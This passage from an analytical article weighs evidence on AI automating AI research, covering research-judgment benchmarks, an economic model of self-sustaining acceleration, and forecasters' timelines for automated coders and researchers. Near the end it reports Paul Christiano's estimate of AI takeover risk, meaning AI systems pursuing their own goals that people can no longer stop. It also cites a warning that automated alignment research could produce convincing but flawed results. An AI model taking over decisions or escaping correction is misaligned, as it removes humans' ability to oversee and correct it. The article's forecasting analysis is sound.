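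These failures may not last. Before the study began, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. This is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument. Much of the work at an AI company comes with a score, and for that work the second premise of Favaro and Clark's reply holds up well. But someone also has to decide which scores are worth improving and when a good score is misleading. Current evidence supports the idea that AI could do most of the incremental work within limits that people set, but gives much less support to the idea that it could set those limits itself.

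### Newer tests of research judgment

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) is a benchmark that compares AI agents' research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Agents built on six recent models searched a collection of earlier papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level in matching the work that the 2026 papers cited, and 18% in matching those papers' ideas. They were better at finding a direction that researchers were pursuing than at turning it into a concrete approach.

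These scores are low, but the benchmark counts the research community's choices as correct. A proposal better than anything published would count as a miss, and researchers sometimes follow fashions that lead nowhere. The scores show that AI agents choose differently from people, but they are only moderate evidence that the agents choose badly.

*rTaste* (October 2026) tests predictions instead. A model proposes five inexpensive experiments, ranks them, and predicts whether each will reach a threshold fixed in advance. This is a sensible test of judgment, because a researcher learns little from an experiment with an obvious outcome and can waste a budget by being confidently wrong. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met the benchmark's standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the proposals that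 both went beyond their source paper and had non-obvious outcomes.

This gives some support to the view that judgment improves along with general ability, as other skills have. But the evidence comes from comparing models at one point in time, and other AI models audited the results. A simulated team of researchers also did no better on average than a single simulated researcher built on the same model. Large numbers of agents helped in the supervision project, where every idea got a score, but they may help much less when a company has to choose between ideas before it sees any results.

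### What would settle the question

The most convincing evidence of progress would come from repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, using fresh unpublished questions and the same budget each time. Graders should not know which papers AI wrote, and some human researchers should attempt the questions under the same limits. If the agents' scores rose from 1 or 2 towards acceptance, research judgment would be improving as coding did. Anthropic could test smaller decisions in a similar way by running its next-step test on moments chosen at random. A win rate that rose above half on those moments would be much stronger evidence of good judgment than 64% on moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

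Another useful measure is how many experiments an agent needs to reach a given result. If a newer model needs 20 attempts where an older one needed 150, it is choosing better. If it still needs 150 but gets through them faster, its judgment hasn't improved, and it will remain a poor guide to experiments that are too expensive to repeat.

The opposite conclusion would be reasonable if several more generations of models got better at engineering but still abandoned good ideas after weak tests and answered serious criticism with caveats. The case for it would be stronger if this continued after companies had trained their models specifically for judgment. Such training is possible for at least some choices. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, labelled each pair with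 the idea that scored better, and trained small models to predict the winner.

No such labels exist for many of the most important choices, such as whether a new safety test measures the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on these questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Reviewers could then give the same grades to a model that had learned to choose better and one that had learned to write more convincing papers, and a company might discover the difference only after training a successor on the results.

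## When faster research would speed itself up further

AI has probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, even with people choosing most of the projects. This could be a one-time increase in pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. Continuing acceleration depends on a loop in which better models do more research, the research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces still better models.

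The feedback loop can weaken at each step. A better model may not speed up research much if people still have to choose the experiments, or if no chips are free to run them. More research may turn up few improvements because researchers have already found the easy ones. More efficient training may not make the next model better at research, for example if good training data runs short.

Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. Engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips, yet the semiconductor industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. For AI research to keep speeding itself up, the help AI provides has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

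### The part of the work that stays slow

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall gain in speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, only five times faster than before.

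A company in this position gains little by making AI quicker at what it already does. If AI did its 80% of the work a hundred times faster rather than ten, the project would run 4.8 times faster than without AI. If AI instead took over another ten days of the work at the old tenfold rate, the project would run 5.3 times faster.

The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is an example of this limit. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If Claude cuts the writing to half a day, the whole change takes a day and a half instead of five days. Even if a model wrote the code in five minutes, the review would still take a day. Having Claude review changes too raises p.

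The company reports the same problem outside engineering. Its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, so the bottleneck has moved towards research judgment, where the evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed way of working, but a company can change how it works. It might favour projects that automatic tests can check, or accept less review of code that matters little. The law also measures only the gain from today's model, not whether that gain leads to a better model that can take over more of the work.

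### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Economists have a standard model of innovation for this kind of problem, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt it to AI. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. Their version has four main quantities:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If a company needs only a third as much training compute to reach the same level of ability, A has tripled.
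- Ȧ is the rate at which researchers add to A.
- R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments.
- C is the capability of the models, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The links between them are elasticities. The elasticity ε(R,C), for instance, is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Progress speeds itself up, with no additional staff or chips, if

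[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The fraction in brackets is the return to research, which is low when improvements quickly become harder to find. The next factor is how much research effort a better model adds, and the last is how much capability a company gets from more efficient training. The three are multiplied together, so a very low value for any one is enough to stop the acceleration.

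In the simplest case, the return to research is 1 and twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast. Once a company has doubled its efficiency, doubling it again takes twice as much research. The next doubling is therefore faster if the better model more than doubles research effort, and slower if it less than doubles it. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

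| Growth in effort per doubling of efficiency | Left side of the condition | 2nd doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 0.93 | 12.6 months | 15.5 months | 20 months |
| 2.1 times | 1.07 | 11.4 months | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, because the second doublings differ by only about five weeks. But the eleventh doubling takes the slower company almost three times as long as the faster one. In the faster case, the doubling times add up to no more than 21 years however many doublings there are, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after 21 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. No real process reaches infinity, and they expect the elasticities to change along the way, so a self-sustaining acceleration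 could begin and later die out.

Feedback also matters below the threshold, as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. The left side of the condition, F, is the strength of the feedback. If F is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half its size, which leads to another a quarter the size of the first, and so on. Together they add up to twice the original improvement. In general, the pace of progress settles at 1/(1 − F) times what it would have been without AI. With F at 0.5, a company can therefore improve its models twice as fast permanently, without any self-sustaining acceleration.

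### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the three factors. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency in pre-training was estimated to triple each year while staff and chips also roughly tripled. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch AI's index rise with training compute. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

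Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A little over a year later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over the 16 points, that is 9% a point, the best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make, and it puts F at about 0.56. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point had been rising and might soon cross the threshold.

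Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, call this calibration "very loose" in a METR note with the same title as the paper. The fourfold gain is probably too high. With the 2.5-fold gain that Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's line counts, the figure would be about 6% a point and F would be 0.37. Even these values may be too high, because a large part of research effort is compute, so it grows less than people's productivity does.

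The return to research could shift the result the other way. The tripling in efficiency covers only pre-training, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point. A gain of 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a gain of 6% would not. However, research effort may have grown much faster than threefold lately, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The inputs are too uncertain to rule out either side of the threshold, though most combinations of them fall below it.

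METR's November findings fit this picture. They imply that AI multiplied the pace at Anthropic by about 1.7. If the pace has settled, 1/(1 − F) = 1.7 and F is 0.41, inside the range from 0.37 to 0.56. Moderate feedback would be enough to double the pace, without self-sustaining acceleration. But METR's result makes it hard to defend the view that feedback is close to zero.

The true strength may be higher than 0.41, because the pace has probably not settled. The models that Anthropic finished training in September and October had hardly begun to contribute to research when METR took its measurements. Staff polls are also weak evidence that the gain per point is rising. The productivity gain that staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model. If Anthropic gains about 26 points a year and the two models are three months apart, that doubling works out to 11% a point,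 which is above 9% but below 15%.

METR itself was more worried. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it adds that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing their training methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on the share of research budgets spent on agents, although it is one of the model's most important inputs.

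### Whether AI labour can replace chips

AI systems that do research need compute, and so do their experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest went largely on experiments. OpenAI may have used more compute on experiments than its research needed, because a company with plenty of chips has little reason to economise.

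If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and every useful experiment needs the same number of chips, having ten times as many capable researchers won't let it run more. The new researchers can help only by choosing and designing experiments better. Economists would call labour and compute strong complements in this case. If the new researchers can find small experiments that answer the same questions, or rewrite the code so that each experiment needs half the chips, labour partly replaces compute. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which lies between these cases, is that each tenfold increase in labour would make research about 3.5 times as fast.

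Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this directly, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the result was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The randomised experiment would be expensive, but a survey would cost almost nothing, and even rough answers would add to what outsiders know.

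The evidence for a related limit is better. Hans Gundlach and others, whose work the paper summarises, found that algorithmic progress in pre-training gave a gain of about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many improvements apparently deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. If so, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing could keep inventing better methods but gain less and less from them. In an extreme version of the model, capability stops rising until the company gets more training compute, however good its algorithms become.

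Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies have had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs, because they have had more compute to use every year, while an AI system working with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, gives this reply some support. The time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. But contestants could use ideas that companies had found with far more compute, so the contest doesn't show how much AI researchers could discover without that compute.

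METR also used nanoGPT to test whether agents would make more progress if more money was spent on them. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's contributions cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed and tapered off much more slowly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, argues that a company in this situation should spend on agents first and then on people, who remain useful until AI can do all of the research. More compute for today's agents would then do little for the feedback loop, and only more capable agents would strengthen it. METR's result comes from a single series of agent attempts in July, so a newer model may already get further before its results level off.

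METR tentatively found that Anthropic faces no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which makes a sudden stop in 2027 less likely. But this finding is little evidence of what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by a hundred.

Chips and power could limit progress even if research needed few experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in training compute, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. The largest training runs have therefore been taking up a growing share of all chips, which can't continue forever. In the model, training compute and efficiency multiply each other, so compute that grows 4.5 times a year contributes nearly 60% of the growth in capability, and efficiency that triples each year contributes the rest. If training compute stopped growing, AI would have to more than double the growth in efficiency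 to keep models improving at the same pace.

Local politics is part of the constraint. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. However, better models bring in revenue, which is already growing about threefold a year at AI companies and pays for more chips and data. This second loop can strengthen the first, but it is slower because chip factories, data centres and power lines take time to build.

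### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI has made research much faster, public records of discoveries might show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery from about January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's researchers checked what they could.

The rate clearly rose for security flaws in software. People reported nine flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Reports of more serious flaws rose less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, though attacks often come months or years after a flaw is found.

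Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the amount is harder to measure. Submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found in June that papers on the site did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. METR checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, which it considers weak evidence of acceleration.

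METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of improvements to algorithms, the category closest to AI R&D. These included the nanoGPT contest, a similar contest for recognising images, and the chess program Stockfish, which has been gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI has contributed five improvements to nanoGPT and cut the record in the image contest by about 23%, but neither contribution was large by historical standards.

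METR finds this somewhat puzzling, because AI has done so well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent more money using AI to find security flaws. AI companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, which would fit METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. Outsiders also don't have the same tools, because Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models.

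Amdahl's law provides another explanation. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made one important part of the software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. That part must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AI needs to find many such improvements, or improve the parts that take up most of the time, before the overall pace changes much. The flat public records are therefore modest evidence that feedback is weak outside the companies, and they provide very little evidence about feedback inside them.

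### Three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which correspond to different values in the model. In the first, progress stalls. This could happen because ε(C,A) falls towards zero, so that more efficient training no longer makes models more capable, or because chips, power and staff stop growing while F is still below 1. If F is 0.56 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second would take 16 months and the sixth about four and a half years.

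Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off. However, all its measurements come from years when companies added chips and staff very quickly, so they can't show how much progress would continue if that growth ended.

In the second future, gains compound while people still set directions and judge results. F is between 0 and 1, and the numbers of chips and staff keep growing. Current evidence fits this future best. Values of F between 0.4 and 0.6 would eventually make progress about 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast as without AI. F could also rise above 1 for a while as AI takes over more tasks, until the work left to people limits the pace of progress.

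Anthropic suggests that in this future 100 people could do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. For a hundredfold gain, the work that people still do at their old speed can make up at most 1% of the original total, and for a thousandfold gain, at most 0.1%. Anthropic describes setting directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction is 5% and people still do it at their old speed, the gain is at most twentyfold. To reach the larger gains, AI would have to speed up setting directions too, which would bring this future close to the third.

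In the third future, AI systems build their successors without human researchers, and Anthropic expects the pace to depend on compute and on how efficiently the systems use it. F can still be below 1, so full recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If F were 0.8, AI would progress five times as fast as long as the supply of chips kept growing. If the supply stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. The systems would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if F were above 1, and only until some other limit lowered F again.

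Anthropic expects a system that can automate AI R&D to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure, and think an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow skills whose results a computer can check. Those skills are enough to sustain the acceleration, because it only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. A company's models could then improve rapidly at mathematics and writing training code while its customers in medicine or law noticed much less change.

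## How forecasters arrive at dates, and why they differ

To put a date on any of these futures, a forecaster has to choose something measurable, decide what value it will have when AI reaches the milestone, and estimate how quickly it will reach that value. The AI Futures Project publishes these choices, which makes its forecasts easier to examine than most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead use the same model but enter their own estimates, and their dates are often a year or more apart.

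### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

For most of 2026, the main forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead was for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model originally relied on METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and the gain in coding productivity as measures.

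A forecaster using the time horizon chooses how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo chose three years, then cut it to one after Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of just under two and a half hours at METR's usual ratio between the two. Getting from there to a working year takes 9.7 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2029, and a three-year requirement would add about six months. The project's own dates are earlier because, in its model, progress can speed up as AI gets close to the milestone.

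Nobody knows how long a task AI systems must be able to complete before they can design their own successors, or whether any length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shrink, which can move the date by years.

The revenue method relies on the fact that, so far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first gets an Automated Coder, then uses this relationship to estimate the corresponding capability score. If the guess were a hundred times today's revenue, the Automated Coder would be 30 points away, or two years at 15 points a year.

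Revenue also depends on how much of its compute a company sells and at what margin, so it can change even when the models don't. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* allows for this by assuming that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. At the assumed rates, the hypothetical case would take 2.4 to 2.9 years instead of two.

The three forecasters put the most weight on the productivity gain, mainly because they have a better idea of how large a gain would correspond to an Automated Coder.

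### The productivity method, worked through

A gain of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how much engineers produce, so only the part above 1 is AI's contribution. The method subtracts one from today's gain, doubles the remainder at regular intervals, and finds the date when the total reaches the required level:

gain after t months = 1 + (gain today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current gain of 2, a doubling time (d) of five months and a required gain of 20. The quantity that doubles is the gain minus one, which starts at 1 and reaches 2 by January 2027, 4 by June, 8 by November and 16 by April 2028. Adding the one back gives gains of 3, 5, 9 and 17 on those dates, and the gain reaches 20 in May 2028.

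The starting value of 2 is illustrative, because estimates vary widely. A METR study from February 2026 found gains of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 4. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This suggests that AI is now worth more to them than an extra colleague, but it doesn't give a number for the formula.

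The table shows what happens to the date when one input changes and the other two stay at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Gain today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Gain today is 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Gain today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | June 2029 |
| Required gain is 32 | September 2028 |

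A moderate error in the starting value matters less than an error in the doubling time, which affects the whole path. Halving the part of the starting value above 1 delays the forecast by only one doubling. The evidence for the doubling time is limited. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the gain rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months, because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend and made the rise look steeper. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that the gain is growing more slowly.

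Staff probably exaggerate the gain. If they always exaggerate the part of the gain above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But a small error in the first survey makes a large difference because the values are so low, and a staff poll can hardly distinguish a gain of 1.25 from one of 1.5. If the true gain at that point was 1.5 instead of 1.25, there were only 2.6 doublings, and the corrected doubling time rises from 3.5 months to 4.8.

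### How the medians moved in 2026

A forecaster's median is the date for which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have happened by then. The last row of this table is for a harder milestone than the others, because in November the project switched to forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
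| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates at the start of the year came from a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mostly because METR's revised tests and three new AI models pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

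The change in August was smaller. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on the time horizon, the productivity gain and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. This is somewhat reassuring, but the methods were not independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and they share the same assumptions about how fast capability will grow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

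The ranges around these medians are also wide. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He had set his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

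All three clarified in August that their forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible. They had not previously made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing it down.

### Why the November dates are in 2027

If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration that METR found, it has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) arrived at the same figure and compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario their project published in 2025.

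In that scenario, increasingly automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The project intended it to show unusually fast progress. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by someone who worked on the scenario, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case and says Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 before publication. By November 2026, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

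In August the project had estimated that actual progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That comparison covered many measures, and AI's effect on research lagged well behind most of the others. This measure is now ahead, but only according to one company's estimate.

A speed-up of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. In August, the chance of reaching it by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. The project then tried several ways of extrapolating from the new figure.

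| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the productivity gain that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the gain added by each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-sustaining acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
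| Keep only those runs of the August model that show a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, but it is the hardest to trust. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either one may be wrong, and this method assumes the observation is right. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs that reach 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but came to no firm conclusion.

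The straight-line method assumes that AI systems' research judgment will keep improving at its recent pace, without further acceleration, until it matches that of the best human researchers. But METR measured that pace on well-specified tasks, and agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether an idea deserved more work. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research judgment, though again on tasks with checkable answers. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. That is a reason to take the straight-line method seriously, but it doesn't establish how fast research judgment will improve.

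All the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median moved forward by about three years. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 there will be an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

I don't think the weak points in METR's evidence justify dismissing the whole update, but the size of the update does depend on the middle of METR's range. At the bottom of the range, where the total acceleration is 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.2, which is what Lifland and colleagues assume for May and would fit Greenblatt's earlier expectation. The case for 2027 would then rest mainly on the older evidence, which in August had left Lifland's median for this milestone at around 2030.

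thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if development continued without a slowdown and still produced nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

### Clark, OpenAI and Christiano

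Clark reached his dates by looking at the benchmarks together, without a formal model. In May 2026 he gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no people doing the research, and about 60% by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026. These figures imply that if no such system exists by the end of 2027, the chance of one in 2028 is about 43%, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in that year.

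Clark expects the extra year to matter because AI research needs some creativity, which models had not yet shown in a major way. If the system has not arrived by the end of 2028, he thinks current technology will have proved fundamentally deficient and people will have to invent something new. Few forecasters commit to a test like this. But a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could also delay the system past 2028. OpenAI already paused some of its reinforcement learning in 2026 to strengthen its security. A missed date would therefore be evidence of a deficiency in the technology only if companies were trying to build the system and had enough compute to succeed.

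OpenAI wants to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. OpenAI did announce its research intern on schedule, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded. The automated researcher would work under human supervision, so it could arrive on time and still not meet Clark's criteria. OpenAI also says its reports on the subject do not mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, which it does not yet know how to achieve safely.

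In November, Paul Christiano discussed more dangerous events. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but was speaking for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions people make today, and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the risk would be about 50% if companies developed AI as fast and as easily as they could.

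*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. This figure bears more directly on when AI might design its successors. A superintelligence could also do AI research, so he must give at least the same chance to an automated AI researcher. He had revised his views because of METR's report and how well AI now does at mathematics and computer science research.

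Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult, and that any probability is somebody's subjective opinion. Mother Jones reports that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community, and that even in that community most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Members of a small group read the same reports and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

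A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, is more cautious. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* reports that, according to some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. On METR's tests, going from tasks of one working week in September 2026 to three working months by June 2028 would take 3.6 doublings, or one every 5.8 months, which is slower than the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Research projects may be harder to automate, though, because they can need far more judgment than tests of the same length.

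### The slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

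The condition is easy to miss. If the experts' 80% applies, a conditional median of 2050 means only about a 40% chance by that year. The definition is also very demanding, because an AI that could do everything except the work of a good therapist would not meet it. The date depends on when most of the panel agrees, which could be some time after the system first exists.

A single date for AGI combines several beliefs. Someone may expect AGI late because they doubt that AI will soon match the best researchers, or because they doubt that much else would follow if it did. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the same institute that tried to separate these two doubts. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a more than threefold acceleration, supposing that AI matched top human researchers by 2027. A larger survey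 of this kind would show much more clearly where forecasters disagree than another round of AGI dates would.

In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each question. Neither question is about AI research. The second, harder one also requires physical skills, such as assembling a model car, but a system could be an excellent AI researcher without them.

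The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the evidence supports a very wide range of dates. His 80% range for AGI runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years. That chance is high enough to justify urgent preparation, but the width of the range makes it risky to rely on plans that only make sense if AGI comes soon. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Slower growth in compute would push back nearly every date based on recent trends.

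In September 2026 Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, as saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His objection includes no date, and it doesn't rule out a language model that is good enough at AI research to design a better one. But if he is right that something essential is missing, a series of successors could stop well short of human-level intelligence unless one of them found what was missing. Clark would come to a similar conclusion if his own forecast failed in 2028.

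### Which disagreements are real

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
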